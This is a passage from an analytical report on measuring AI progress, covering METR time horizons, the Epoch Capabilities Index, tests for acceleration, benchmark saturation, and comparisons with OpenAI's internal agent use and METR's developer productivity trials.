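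The two best-known figures are about one hour in March 2025 and 27 hours in November 2026. Comparing them directly would imply log₂(27) = 4.75 doublings in 20 months, or one every 4.2 months. This is slower than METR's own figure of 3.6 months, at which one hour would have grown to 47 hours over the same period.

The two horizons come from different tasks, so the comparison combines a change in the models with a change in the test. Changing the test can have a large effect. When METR moved to Time Horizon 1.1, its estimate for the same model, GPT-5, rose from 138 minutes (the 137 in the example above, rounded slightly differently) to 214. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, an increase of that size would look like more than two months of progress.

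GPT-4 moved in the opposite direction. The table compares GPT-5 with the November 2023 version of GPT-4, which came out 21 months earlier.

| Tasks used | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original tasks for both | 8.5 minutes | 138 minutes | 16 times | 5.2 months |
| Time Horizon 1.1 for both | 3.6 minutes | 214 minutes | 59 times | 3.6 months |
| Original tasks for GPT-4, Time Horizon 1.1 for GPT-5 | 8.5 minutes | 214 minutes | 25 times | 4.5 months |

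The mixed comparison gives a doubling time that neither set of tasks supports. To measure progress since March 2025, METR would need to run Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the November tasks. The new tasks might be harder or easier for an AI than older ones that take a person equally long, which would change the starting figure.

Using the same tasks for both models removes this problem but doesn't show which set of tasks gives the right rate. METR thinks the newer tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, but considers them better overall.

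The surrounding software also affects the results, as it does with games. METR switched from its own testing software to Inspect, a system from the UK AI Security Institute. On the original tasks, this changed Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon from 122 to 164 minutes and o3's from 94 to 78. The intervals for these estimates are wide, and some of the change is chance, but METR found evidence that o3 did do better in the old software.

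Time Horizon 1.1 gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet a horizon of 60 minutes and Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released nine months later, a horizon of 320 minutes. The doubling time between them is 3.7 months, close to the November figure. This estimate is rough because the 95% interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes, and those limits would give doubling times of 6.0 and 2.5 months.

### Tasks that are tidier than real work

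Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how researchers, engineers and businesspeople share the chart to suggest that AI may soon replace much of the knowledge workforce. The tasks are a poor basis for that conclusion because they come with clear instructions and an automatic test, and an agent can do most of them without looking at a picture.

METR says that even an eight-hour horizon wouldn't mean that AI could automate every job, because most jobs involve other people and have goals that software can't score. It expects horizons to differ enormously between kinds of work. In its follow-up studies, agents did substantially worse when METR judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests.

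The remaining disagreement is about the rate of improvement. A model could be much worse at real work than at METR's tasks and still be improving equally fast at both. Kwa and colleagues tested this by rating their longer tasks for 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether the task was novel or the situation changed while the agent was working. Among tasks of the same length, models did worse on the messier ones. But their success rose at a similar pace on the messier half of the tasks and the tidier half, and neither showed signs of a plateau.

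"Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks" also applied its method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of repairs to real software projects. The trend was again exponential, with an even shorter doubling time. The paper suggests this may be because the time estimates for the easier repairs were too low.

These replies are reasonable, but they rely on models from 2025 or earlier and on tasks that software could score. Kwa and colleagues acknowledged that progress might be slower on the work needed to automate a software engineer's job. Naam (2026) adds to this doubt in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing that horizons on work inside OpenAI and Google are far shorter than METR's results imply, and that the gap is growing.

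### The shape of the curve

METR's curve has only two adjustable numbers, so the 80% horizon depends partly on results for much longer or shorter tasks. METR (2026) explains that a model can get better at long tasks and end up with a lower 80% horizon, because the extra successes flatten the curve, which may then cross 80% at a shorter length. METR says a more flexible curve would be better, but it kept the simple one partly so that people would understand the method, and partly because the 80% figure began as little more than a check on the main result.

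METR's formula uses log₂(t), where t is the time a task takes a human, so it assumes that each doubling of t makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian replaced log₂(t) with a flexible curve and estimated its shape from METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models. They repeatedly fitted the curve to four fifths of the data and predicted the results in the remaining fifth. Their predictions were better than those from METR's approach.

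Researchers found that tasks that take people about 30 minutes are hardly any harder for AI than tasks that take about 2 minutes. A modest improvement could therefore raise a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30. Going from 30 minutes to 5 hours is also a tenfold increase, but it requires a much greater improvement in ability.

This could have made progress look too fast while models were in that range. On the Time Horizon 1.1 tasks, the early versions of GPT-4 had horizons of about 3.5 minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 60 minutes, so between 2023 and early 2025 models crossed nearly the whole flat stretch. It can't explain the growth from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5, because both have horizons above 30 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

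*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long because they describe a task of typical difficulty for its length, while real tasks vary in difficulty. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of finishing a typical one-hour task. If half of all one-hour tasks are easier than this by two units of log-odds and half are harder by the same amount, its chances are 97% and 35%. The average is 66%, so the length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time must be less than an hour.

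The arithmetic is correct, but it isn't clear that METR's estimates have this fault. METR fits its curve to easy and hard tasks together, so the curve should already be close to the average chance. According to the same analysis, the correction would delay forecasts by at most about a year, because it lowers every model's horizon without changing the trend much.

In March 2026, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in regularisation, a technique that stops a fitted curve from following random variation too closely. The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had less effect on older ones. If it lowered Opus 4.5's horizon by the full 20% and left Claude 3.7 Sonnet's unchanged, the doubling time between them would be 4.3 months instead of 3.7.

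### Uncertain human times

The scale depends on the human times, which are least reliable for the longest tasks. In Time Horizon 1.1, METR used expert estimates instead of measured times for 29% of all tasks, but for 26 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Timing people on such long tasks is expensive. Having two people attempt each of 50 40-hour tasks would require METR to pay for 4,000 hours of skilled work, compared with 2,529 hours for all the timing in the original study.

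Errors in METR's task times affect the doubling time less if they apply equally to every task. If all the times were twice as long as they should be, every horizon would also be twice as long, but the ratio between two models' horizons would stay the same. Errors that apply mainly to long tasks matter more. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 60-minute horizon is right, but the experts guessed twice the true time for the tasks that determine Opus 4.5's horizon, then Opus 4.5's correct horizon would be 160 minutes and the doubling time would be 6.4 months. If the experts had guessed half the true time, the doubling time would be 2.6 months.

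METR also calculates human times from successful attempts only. In the original study, skilled people made 558 attempts at the longer tasks and succeeded in 286, just over half. Those who gave up would probably have needed more time than those who finished, so the recorded times may be too short. The human success rate was also close to the 50% standard used for AI, though on a different mix of tasks.

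ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis to test how much these problems matter. METR treats each human time as exact, but the reanalysis allowed for the small number of attempts, the failures, and the tasks with no successful human attempt. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version.

The horizons themselves were much less certain. Taking failed attempts into account raised them by 28% to 47%. If METR's human times were all too long or all too short by the typical difference between two people, the horizons would be off by a factor of 2.3. With errors up to that size, a horizon estimated at 27 hours could really be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

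ErnestScribbler couldn't test for one possible bias without more data from METR. If METR gave the harder tasks to its most capable people, the recorded times for those tasks would be shorter than if the people who did the easy tasks had done them. The horizons of the newest models would then be too low compared with those of older models, and the true doubling time would be shorter than METR's estimate.

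## Capability indices and the question of acceleration

METR's method requires knowing how long each task takes a person. A capability index avoids this requirement by combining scores from many existing benchmarks into one number for each model. It also covers more subjects than METR's tasks do.

### Putting different tests on one scale

A simple average of benchmark scores would be misleading, because models take different tests. A model with 90% on an easy exam may be weaker than one with 30% on a hard exam. Item response theory, a statistical method that exam designers use to compare people who sat different papers, deals with this problem. It gives each model an ability θ, and each question a difficulty b and a discrimination a. The chance of a correct answer is

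P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

If the model's ability equals the question's difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is 50%. Discrimination controls how sharply the question separates weak models from strong ones. The table shows the chance of a correct answer to two questions, both with a difficulty of 1.

| Model's ability | Discrimination 0.5 | Discrimination 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38% | 12% |
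| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 62% | 88% |

METR's curve has the same form, with the logarithm of the human time in place of the difficulty.

The formula can be used to compare two models that have no test in common. Suppose an old model scores 50% on an easy test, a new model scores 50% on a hard one, and a third model scores 88% on the easy test and 12% on the hard one. If both tests have a discrimination of 1, the third model's capability is 2 units above the difficulty of the easy test and 2 units below that of the hard test. The hard test is therefore 4 units harder, and the new model is 4 units more capable than the old one.

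Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, did this for 179 models and 38 benchmarks. They had 1,324 scores, which covered only about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark. They treated each benchmark as one question, because results for individual questions are often unavailable. Software then adjusted the abilities, difficulties and discriminations until the predicted scores matched the real ones as closely as possible. The calculation didn't use release dates, yet the ability of the best models rose roughly in a straight line over time.

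### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is Epoch AI's regularly updated version of this scale. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks and gives the number of scored models as 264. The size of a point is arbitrary, and the scale has no maximum. Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

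A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to get a score. Epoch AI takes the model's best result on each one and corrects for lucky guesses and faulty questions. For example, the first version of FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, had an error rate of 43% in its easier tiers, so the highest possible score was 57%. Epoch AI therefore counts a raw score of 40% as about 70%.

The index seems to measure something general. Ho and colleagues used it to predict the logarithm of METR's time horizons and got an R² of 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect match. The 18 individual benchmarks with enough data for the same test had a median R² of 0.62.

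A single number can still hide large differences between subjects. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra an overall score of 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 164, but on software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164. Players in *AAAWorld* nevertheless rated Astra's games about 9 points higher than Fable 5.1's on the Easy tasks. Anyone who used the software score to choose a model for building games would therefore have picked the one whose games these players rated lower. The index includes chess puzzles and other tests of playing games, but none of the game-building benchmarks.

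### The latest trend

Epoch AI fitted separate trends to two groups of record-setting models, using data from 1 September 2026. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, gained 14 points a year from September 2024. Earlier models and later ones without this feature gained 6 points a year.

When the ECI launched, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. If that is still true, 14 points a year means a doubling every 12 / (14 / 5) = 4.3 months, a little slower than the 3.6 months METR reported in November. The two figures aren't fully independent, because METR's time horizons are now one of the 59 benchmarks in the index.

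The newest scores are above the trend. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 when Anthropic released it on 9 November, beating the previous record of 169, set by GPT-6 Astra. The trend for that week was 168, so Fable 5.2 was about five months ahead of the trend. However, the 90% prediction interval ran from 164.5 to 174.1, so a score this high was unlikely but possible without any change in the trend.

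In the months before that record, progress seemed to have nearly stopped. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7 in April, and by 1 September the best score was only 162.5, almost 3 points below the trend. Ten weeks later, the record was more than 11 points higher. The rate from April to November was about 22 points a year, but it is inflated because the period ends on an unusually good result.

Small differences in score also mean little. Epoch AI estimates all the models' scores together, so new results can change old scores, and in November it also changed its statistical method. Astra's score went from 166 to 169, a change equal to two and a half months of progress at the trend rate. Bogaart and colleagues estimate a 72% probability that Astra is more capable than Opus 5.5, so even a model's rank can be uncertain.

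### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

In April 2026, Epoch AI published a study of whether progress had sped up. It used four measures:

- The ECI, with an added result for GPT-3.5 that took the data back to March 2022.
- The logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon.
- An index of several maths benchmarks, calculated from results on individual questions.
- An index based on WeirdML V2, in which models write code to solve unusual machine learning problems.

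The researchers fitted eight curves to each measure. In the table, y is the score, t is the time in years since the first result, and the other letters are numbers that the software adjusts to fit the data.

| Curve | Formula | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| One line | y = a + bt | A constant pace |
| Two lines | Separate a and b for reasoning and other models | A jump, a change of pace, or both |
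| Line with a possible bend | One change of slope, if the data support it | The pace changed at some date |
| Logarithmic speed-up | y = a + t(b + c ln t) | The pace rises, but by less each year |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | The pace rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | The pace rises as a power of time |
| Exponential | y = a + be^(ct) | The pace grows by the same percentage each year |
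| Hyperbolic | y = a + b / (t₀ − t) | The score becomes infinite at time t₀ |

The study used the logarithm of the time horizon, so a straight line means a constant doubling time. An exponential curve on the same scale would mean the doubling time keeps getting shorter.

A more flexible curve nearly always fits past data better, even if it is useless for forecasting, so the researchers judged each curve by how well it predicted results left out of the fit. For the ECI, they first fitted the curves to data up to June 2024 and measured their prediction errors for later models. They then added one result at a time, refitting the curves and measuring the errors again, until the data ran out. They had decided in advance to focus on predictions up to six months ahead.

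Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Across those three, the two separate lines gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started at a higher level than other models and then improved about two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration, and a single line predicted its results best.

The WeirdML result could mean that the acceleration was limited to certain kinds of work. On this benchmark, models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use other tools, and developers have not focused their recent training on those conditions. But WeirdML V2 had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a real acceleration could have been hard to detect.

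The other three measures consist mostly of maths and programming, where software can easily check the answers. They also overlap, because several of the maths benchmarks count towards the ECI. They are therefore weaker evidence for a general acceleration than three unrelated measures would be.

### Frequent releases and faster progress

Developers now release models more often, and this alone can look like acceleration. If a company's best internal model improves by 12 points a year and the company releases a model once a year, the public version is on average 6 points behind the internal one. If the company switches to monthly releases, the average gap falls to half a point. The best public model then seems to have gained an extra 5.5 points, although the company's research is no faster.

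Epoch AI prepared the data in four ways. The first used every model that set a record, and the second used only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The third used the best available score on each day. The fourth also used daily scores, but drew a straight line from each record to the next so that the score did not stay flat between records.

A period with many model releases could also dominate the test of predictions, so the researchers calculated the errors both per release and per day. Their main conclusions were the same in every version.

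### Why the study gives no exact rate

On each measure, several other accelerating curves predicted almost as well as the two lines. The researchers removed one result at a time, or a tenth of the daily data, and checked whether a different curve then predicted best. This happened often enough that they couldn't settle on one formula.

Suppose one curve rises by a steady 14 points a year and another accelerates, following 10t + 2t², where t is in years. Both gain 28 points in the first two years, and they are never more than 2 points apart in that time. The 90% interval for a single model, Fable 5, is about 3 points either side of its score, so a few noisy results could hardly distinguish the two curves. Over the next two years, however, the first gains another 28 points and the second gains 44.

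Earlier work by Ho and colleagues shows how easily a false acceleration can appear. They looked for a single change in how fast the best models were improving and found one in April 2024, after which progress was 1.95 times as fast. But when they applied the same method to simulated data with no acceleration, it wrongly found a doubling of the pace 38% of the time on average. The April 2026 study is better evidence because it tested predictions and used more than one measure. Fable 5.2 is only one result, so the simulations are a good reason for caution about it.

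### Does a point always mean the same amount?

Terms like "fast", "accelerating" and "a big leap" make sense only if a unit of capability is the same size everywhere on the scale. Temperature in Celsius works this way, since going from 10 to 20 degrees is the same increase as going from 30 to 40. There is a good argument that no measure of AI capability has this property. If so, the scales can rank models, but the distances between their scores have no firm meaning.

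For the ECI, the distances depend on the formula. If a benchmark has a discrimination of 1, a rise from 50% to 73% counts as one unit of ability, and so does a rise from 73% to 88%. The data can't show that these are equally large improvements. In fact, it is possible to rewrite the whole model with different distances. Let S = e^θ be the model's strength and T = e^b the question's toughness. Then

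P = S^a / (S^a + T^a).

This gives the same chance as the original formula for every model and every question. But if θ goes up by the same amount each year, S is multiplied by the same number each year. A chart of the same test results could therefore show either steady progress or exponential growth.

Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear, meaning that a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. It adds that other things people care about may not rise in proportion. The linearity depends on the choice of formula, and no benchmark result can confirm it. A commenter on *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index* argues that the ECI is more likely than the logarithm of the time horizon to be linear, because the ECI uses more varied data. More data makes the scores more precise and general, but it can't show that the points are equal in size.

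This affects the finding of acceleration, because the two groups of models have scores that barely overlap. The record-setting models without reasoning scored from 126 to 138, while those with reasoning scored from 137 to 162. The claim that the reasoning models improved more than twice as fast assumes that a one-point gain near 150 represents as much improvement as a one-point gain near 130.

One reason to doubt this is that researchers introduced many new benchmarks of maths, programming and multi-step reasoning around 2024. Reasoning models are especially good at these, so the upper part of the scale may give extra weight to their strengths. Tests with many steps can also exaggerate small differences. If one model gets each step right 99% of the time and another 99.5%, their chances of getting all 100 steps of a task right are 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37% and 0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 61%.

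METR's tasks also range from single steps to long projects, so its chart could bend upwards for the same reason. The ECI and the time horizon would then agree partly because both use harder tests for newer models. WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and it is less exposed to this problem because it is a single benchmark.

However, part of the finding doesn't depend on the size of a point. OpenAI's first full reasoning model, o1, scored 142.7 in December 2024. GPT-4.5, the best model without reasoning, came out two months later and scored only 137.6. The order of the two scores is enough to show that o1 was ahead on these benchmarks, so the jump is more certain than the faster pace that followed.

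### Hours as a unit

Time horizons have the same problem, even though hours have a true zero and two hours are always twice as long as one. Equal increases in hours need not be equal increases in ability. Timothy Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives GPT-2 a horizon of about two seconds. METR's estimates for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 were about 5 and 12 hours. The table shows how much of the total progress up to Opus 4.6 came from the step between those last two models.

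| Unit | GPT-2 to Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 | Share from the last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours | 5 | 7 | 58% |
| Doublings | 13.1 | 1.3 | 9% |

If capability were proportional to hours, one minor release would have added more capability than all earlier progress in language models, which is hard to believe. Counting doublings gives a more reasonable answer, but if we choose that unit because its answer looks reasonable, we can't then use it to settle the question.

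Human working times have the same problem. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers of METR's code on the same jobs, but few people would call the maintainers 5 to 18 times as capable. The time a job takes can rise very steeply with its difficulty, so a large ratio in time may reflect a moderate difference in ability.

A measure can be useful without being a true scale of capability. A time horizon of 27 hours predicts which tasks a model can finish, and anyone can test that prediction. An ECI score gives an expected result on each benchmark. "A big leap" can also have a clear meaning if we compare it with the recent pace of improvement. For example, Fable 5.2's 5-point lead over GPT-6 Astra equalled about four months of progress at the trend rate.

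"Acceleration" can mean that an earlier forecast turned out too low. Ho and colleagues found that a straight line through the record scores up to September 2024 slightly underestimated the following year's scores. This finding is useful for forecasting on that one scale, but it doesn't show that AI as a whole is improving faster.

### The shortage of hard tests

All these measures need tests that the best models sometimes fail, and such tests are running out. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, 99.9% on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test.

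Near 100%, tiny differences in a score cause large changes in estimated ability. Rearranging the item response formula gives

θ = b + (1/a) × ln(P / (1 − P)).

With a discrimination of 1, raising a score from 50% to 51% adds 0.04 units of ability, while raising it from 98% to 99% adds 0.70, more than 17 times as much. A few faulty questions or lucky answers can therefore change the result considerably when scores are near 100%. The formula gives no finite ability for a score of 100%.

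The statistical model in Epoch AI's *Methodology* has a similar problem with perfect scores, so they have to count as slightly less than 100%. The exact value matters, because 99% corresponds to 4.6 units above the benchmark's difficulty and 99.9% to 6.9 units. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, identified this as a weakness of the new method. In practice, results on other benchmarks limit the effect, but fewer can do so as more benchmarks saturate.

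Including questions of many difficulties lets a test measure a wider range of models, but less precisely. *A benchmark is a sensor* gives the example of a test with 1,000 questions. If the questions are all about equally hard, the test measures models near that level precisely but is of little use for others. Spreading the same number of questions across many difficulties leaves few at each level, so the results are noisier.

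METR's earlier tasks had this problem at the top of their range. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed the estimate for Opus 4.6, then 14.5 hours, to 8 or 20 hours.

Longer tasks would help, but they are expensive. METR pays people at least $50 an hour, so one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Having two people attempt each of 50 such tasks would cost at least $800,000, not counting the cost of designing the tasks or replacing people who give up. Lee also doubts that METR could find enough experienced programmers, since many would have to leave their jobs for a month.

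Lee estimated in April that tasks of up to 160 hours would keep METR's test useful for at least a couple more years. That now looks optimistic, because at a doubling time of 3.6 months, a horizon of 27 hours would reach 160 hours in about nine months. METR could spend much of that time making the new tasks and timing people on them.

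## Use in real work compared with test results

Many requests at work lack the clear instructions and scoring that benchmark tasks have. AI companies have some of the best records of real requests, because their researchers give agents jobs all day and the sessions leave logs. These researchers also get the strongest models first and know how to use them, so most people's results are probably worse.

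### What OpenAI counted

In 2026, OpenAI published two reports on how its researchers use coding agents, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* in September and *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* on 18 November. "Jagged frontier" is a common term for the way AI can be excellent at one job and poor at another that looks no harder.

For the September report, OpenAI grouped tasks by how long a person would probably need for them. An AI classifier then judged whether the agent had succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks with an unclear outcome. The November report used an updated method. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the share of tasks that agents completed without human intervention:

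| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also depended on the type of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded at 79% of requests to watch a training run for problems, but only 25% of requests to write inference and serving code, which runs a finished model for its users.

OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they assign to agents. If 30% of the work moved from the job with a 25% success rate to the one with a 79% rate, the overall success rate would rise by about 16 percentage points (0.3 × (79 − 25)) with no improvement in the models. Researchers may also have become more ambitious, which would hide some of the real improvement.

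The table understates how useful the agents are to someone willing to help them. In the September report, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed at least one intervention. If that was still true in October, the 35% that agents finished alone were less than half of all successes, so the total success rate was above 70%. This helps explain how OpenAI could say in September that it had an automated "research intern" able to do well-defined tasks of a few days, since its definition of an intern includes human direction.

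Use of agents has grown faster than their success rate. The median OpenAI researcher used about $600 of computation a day in mid-August, at customer prices, and $2,400 in October. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* finds the same pace. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) adds that agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. These figures measure effort, and they also rise when people switch to a more expensive model or leave an agent running longer.

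Some evidence suggests that the effort is worthwhile. OpenAI's researchers now post fewer questions in one of the main internal channels for technical help, and one team has stopped holding office hours for troubleshooting. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's staff to have the best agents for three months, though the question was hypothetical.

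### Naam's factors of 33 and 41

In November, Ramez Naam, a futurist and science fiction writer, used the new data from OpenAI and Google to argue that forecasts based on benchmarks greatly overstate how long a task AI can handle in practice. He had already published a sceptical essay about self-improving AI, *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026).

The argument compares two time horizons at 80% success. One is for real work inside each company, OpenAI and Google. The other is a prediction of what METR would measure for the same models, based on their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The predicted horizon is 33 times the internal one for OpenAI and 41 times for Google. For AI 2027, a well-known scenario published in 2025, the ratios are 111 and 114.

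Naam also estimates a horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models on 1 September, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. Dividing 26.7 hours by these ratios gives the internal horizons, and multiplying those by 33 and 41 gives the predicted horizons.

| At 80% success | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon in real work | 12 minutes | 9 minutes |
| Horizon predicted from the ECI | 6.6 hours | 6.2 hours |
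| Ratio | 33 | 41 |

Naam takes Google's data from the model card for Gemini 4 Argon, a short document in which the developer describes the model and its test results. Google DeepMind updated the card on 13 October. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is also cautious about automated research. It finds no significant acceleration of AI research as a whole, and says that some parts are becoming automated while humans remain involved.

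### Checking the internal horizon

We can use METR's formula to check Naam's figure for OpenAI against the success rates in the first table. We assume all tasks in a group have the same length, 2.8 hours for the first group (the geometric mean of 2 and 4) and 5.7 hours for the second.

In October, the log-odds of success were ln(0.46 / 0.54) = −0.16 for the shorter tasks and ln(0.35 / 0.65) = −0.62 for the longer ones. The longer tasks take twice as long, so each doubling of task length lowers the log-odds by 0.46. For a 50% chance of success, where the log-odds are zero, a task has to be 0.16 / 0.46 = 0.35 doublings shorter than 2.8 hours, which is 2.2 hours. For an 80% chance, where the log-odds are 1.39, the same calculation gives 16 minutes, close to Naam's 12.

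Repeating this for March shows how fast each horizon grew.

| OpenAI's internal horizon | March | October | Growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At 50% success | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 2.6 times | 5 months |
| At 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times | 19 months |

The same four percentages therefore give very different growth rates depending on the success rate chosen. Agents' horizon in real work doubled every five months at 50% success, not much slower than the 3.6 months METR reports for its tests, but hardly changed at 80%. Naam's claim that the gap between forecasts and real work is growing quickly relies on the 80% horizon.

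The 50% horizon is more trustworthy than the 80% horizon because 2.2 hours lies within the range of task lengths in the data. The 80% horizon comes from extending a line from tasks of several hours down to tasks of several minutes, so small errors change it a lot. If October's success rate on the longer tasks had been 36% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 13 minutes, the same as in March, while the 50% horizon would still be 2.2 hours.

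The size of the gap also depends on the success rate used. In November, the best public models METR tested had a 50% horizon of up to 27 hours, about 12 times the 2.2 hours calculated for OpenAI's internal work. That is still a big difference, but much smaller than a factor of 33.

### Are the two horizons comparable?

Naam's predicted horizons come from a broad index that includes a lot of mathematics, and METR didn't measure them, but this probably isn't the main problem. GPT-5's 80% horizon was a little less than a fifth of its 50% horizon. If that proportion holds for a model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours, its 80% horizon is about five hours, only slightly below Naam's predictions of 6.2 and 6.6 hours. The ratios of 133 and 177 are harder to defend, because 26.7 hours is about what METR later measured at 50% success.

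A bigger difference may be whose time is counted. METR's hours are the time a newcomer to the project would need, while OpenAI's estimates may be for someone who already knows the code. If newcomers take 5 to 18 times as long, as METR's contractors did, a task that takes an insider 12 minutes could take a newcomer one to 3.6 hours. The factor of 33 would then fall to between 2 and 7. If OpenAI's estimates are for a newcomer, no correction is needed.

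Some real requests are also impossible, for example because a file is missing or the idea behind an experiment is wrong. Naam discusses this objection in an addendum. If 20% of OpenAI's requests were impossible, regardless of length, the success rates on the remaining tasks would be 0.46 / 0.8 = 57.5% and 0.35 / 0.8 = 43.75%, and the 80% horizon would rise from 16 to 44 minutes. But people can't always know whether a job is possible before they give it to an agent, so such failures still waste their time.

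The internal horizons of 9 and 12 minutes also fall within the flat stretch from 2 to 30 minutes that Nguyen and Fithian found in METR's data. If OpenAI's work has the same pattern, a small gain in reliability could make the 80% horizon several times longer.

Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies. Anthropic has not published comparable data, so nobody outside the company can run the same calculation. METR found that Anthropic's benchmark scores on clearly defined tasks had recently improved 1.9 times as fast as before, but this is again a test result.

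Real projects can also go better than the horizons suggest. Cotra points out that by February 2026 agents had written a web browser and a C compiler and moved a huge game to another platform, though not perfectly. Each would have taken a person weeks or months. These jobs had very precise specifications, while most requests at work are vaguer. A C compiler, for example, has to turn C code into a working program, and anyone can run the result to check.

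There is good evidence that agents are less reliable in everyday research than on METR's tasks. The factors of 33 and 41 are much less certain, and it would be a mistake to divide every benchmark horizon by one of them. Part of the difference comes from how people estimated the hours, and the rest varies from job to job, as the success rates of 79% and 25% show.

### METR's trials with developers

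Success rates don't show how much time people save. An agent can finish a job and still waste a person's time, because someone has to write the instructions, wait, and check the result. METR ran a randomised trial in early 2025 to measure the time saved or lost.

Sixteen experienced open-source developers supplied 246 real tasks from large projects they had worked on for years. METR randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. Most used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% interval of 2% to 39%. Afterwards, the developers thought AI had cut their time by 20%.

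This was surprising because Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about an hour, and many of the trial's tasks were about that long. METR's *Research Update* (2025) suggests that automatic scoring is part of the explanation. METR had an agent attempt 18 tasks from two of the projects. It passed the developers' own tests on 38% of them, but none of its work was good enough to add to the project without changes. Missing documentation and untidy code don't make a test fail, but a maintainer still has to fix them.

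Popular benchmarks have the same weakness. METR reported in a March 2026 note that maintainers would reject many of the agent-written changes that pass SWE-bench Verified, the set of repairs to real projects mentioned earlier. OpenAI had stopped using this benchmark in February because it was increasingly contaminated (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). Models may have seen its problems or solutions in training, which raises their scores without making them more useful.

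METR repeated the trial with newer tools and published an update in February 2026. Developers who had taken part in the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less. Both intervals included zero, running from 38% less time to 9% more for the first group and from 15% less to 9% more for the second. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) nevertheless concludes that recent models speed developers up materially, because the true effect was likely larger than the raw estimates.

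The reason is that some developers didn't want to work without AI, so they refused to join the study or held back the tasks on which they expected AI to help most. For example, suppose all of a developer's tasks take equally long without AI, and AI halves the time for half of them and makes no difference to the others. AI then saves 25% of the developer's time, but if the developer submits only the tasks on which it makes no difference, the trial will show no saving.

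Task times are also becoming hard to measure because many developers now run several agents at once. If a developer starts four jobs together and all of them finish two hours later, each job took two hours by the clock but only half an hour of the developer's day. A trial that times single tasks would miss most of this gain. METR is changing its method and exploring other approaches, such as using software to estimate, from records of agents' work, how much time was saved.

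The two trials still give a rough idea of how time savings change as test results improve. For the returning developers, a job that had taken 119 minutes with AI would now take about 82 minutes, or 31% less. Over roughly the same period, METR's time horizon for the best models rose about fivefold. Savings can't grow as fast as the horizon, because a person still has to decide what to build and check that it works, and those tasks don't get shorter when the model can write more code.

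### From prototype to finished game

The game industry has published much less data on what its agents achieve, but it has published some on how widely people use AI. In the Game Developers Conference's 2026 survey of about 2,300 professionals, 36% said they used generative AI at work. Of these, 81% used it for research and brainstorming, 47% for help with code, 35% for prototypes and 5% for features that players would see. That means about one in eight of all respondents used it for prototypes. The survey came out in January, months before models could build the games of that summer and autumn, so the figures are probably higher now.

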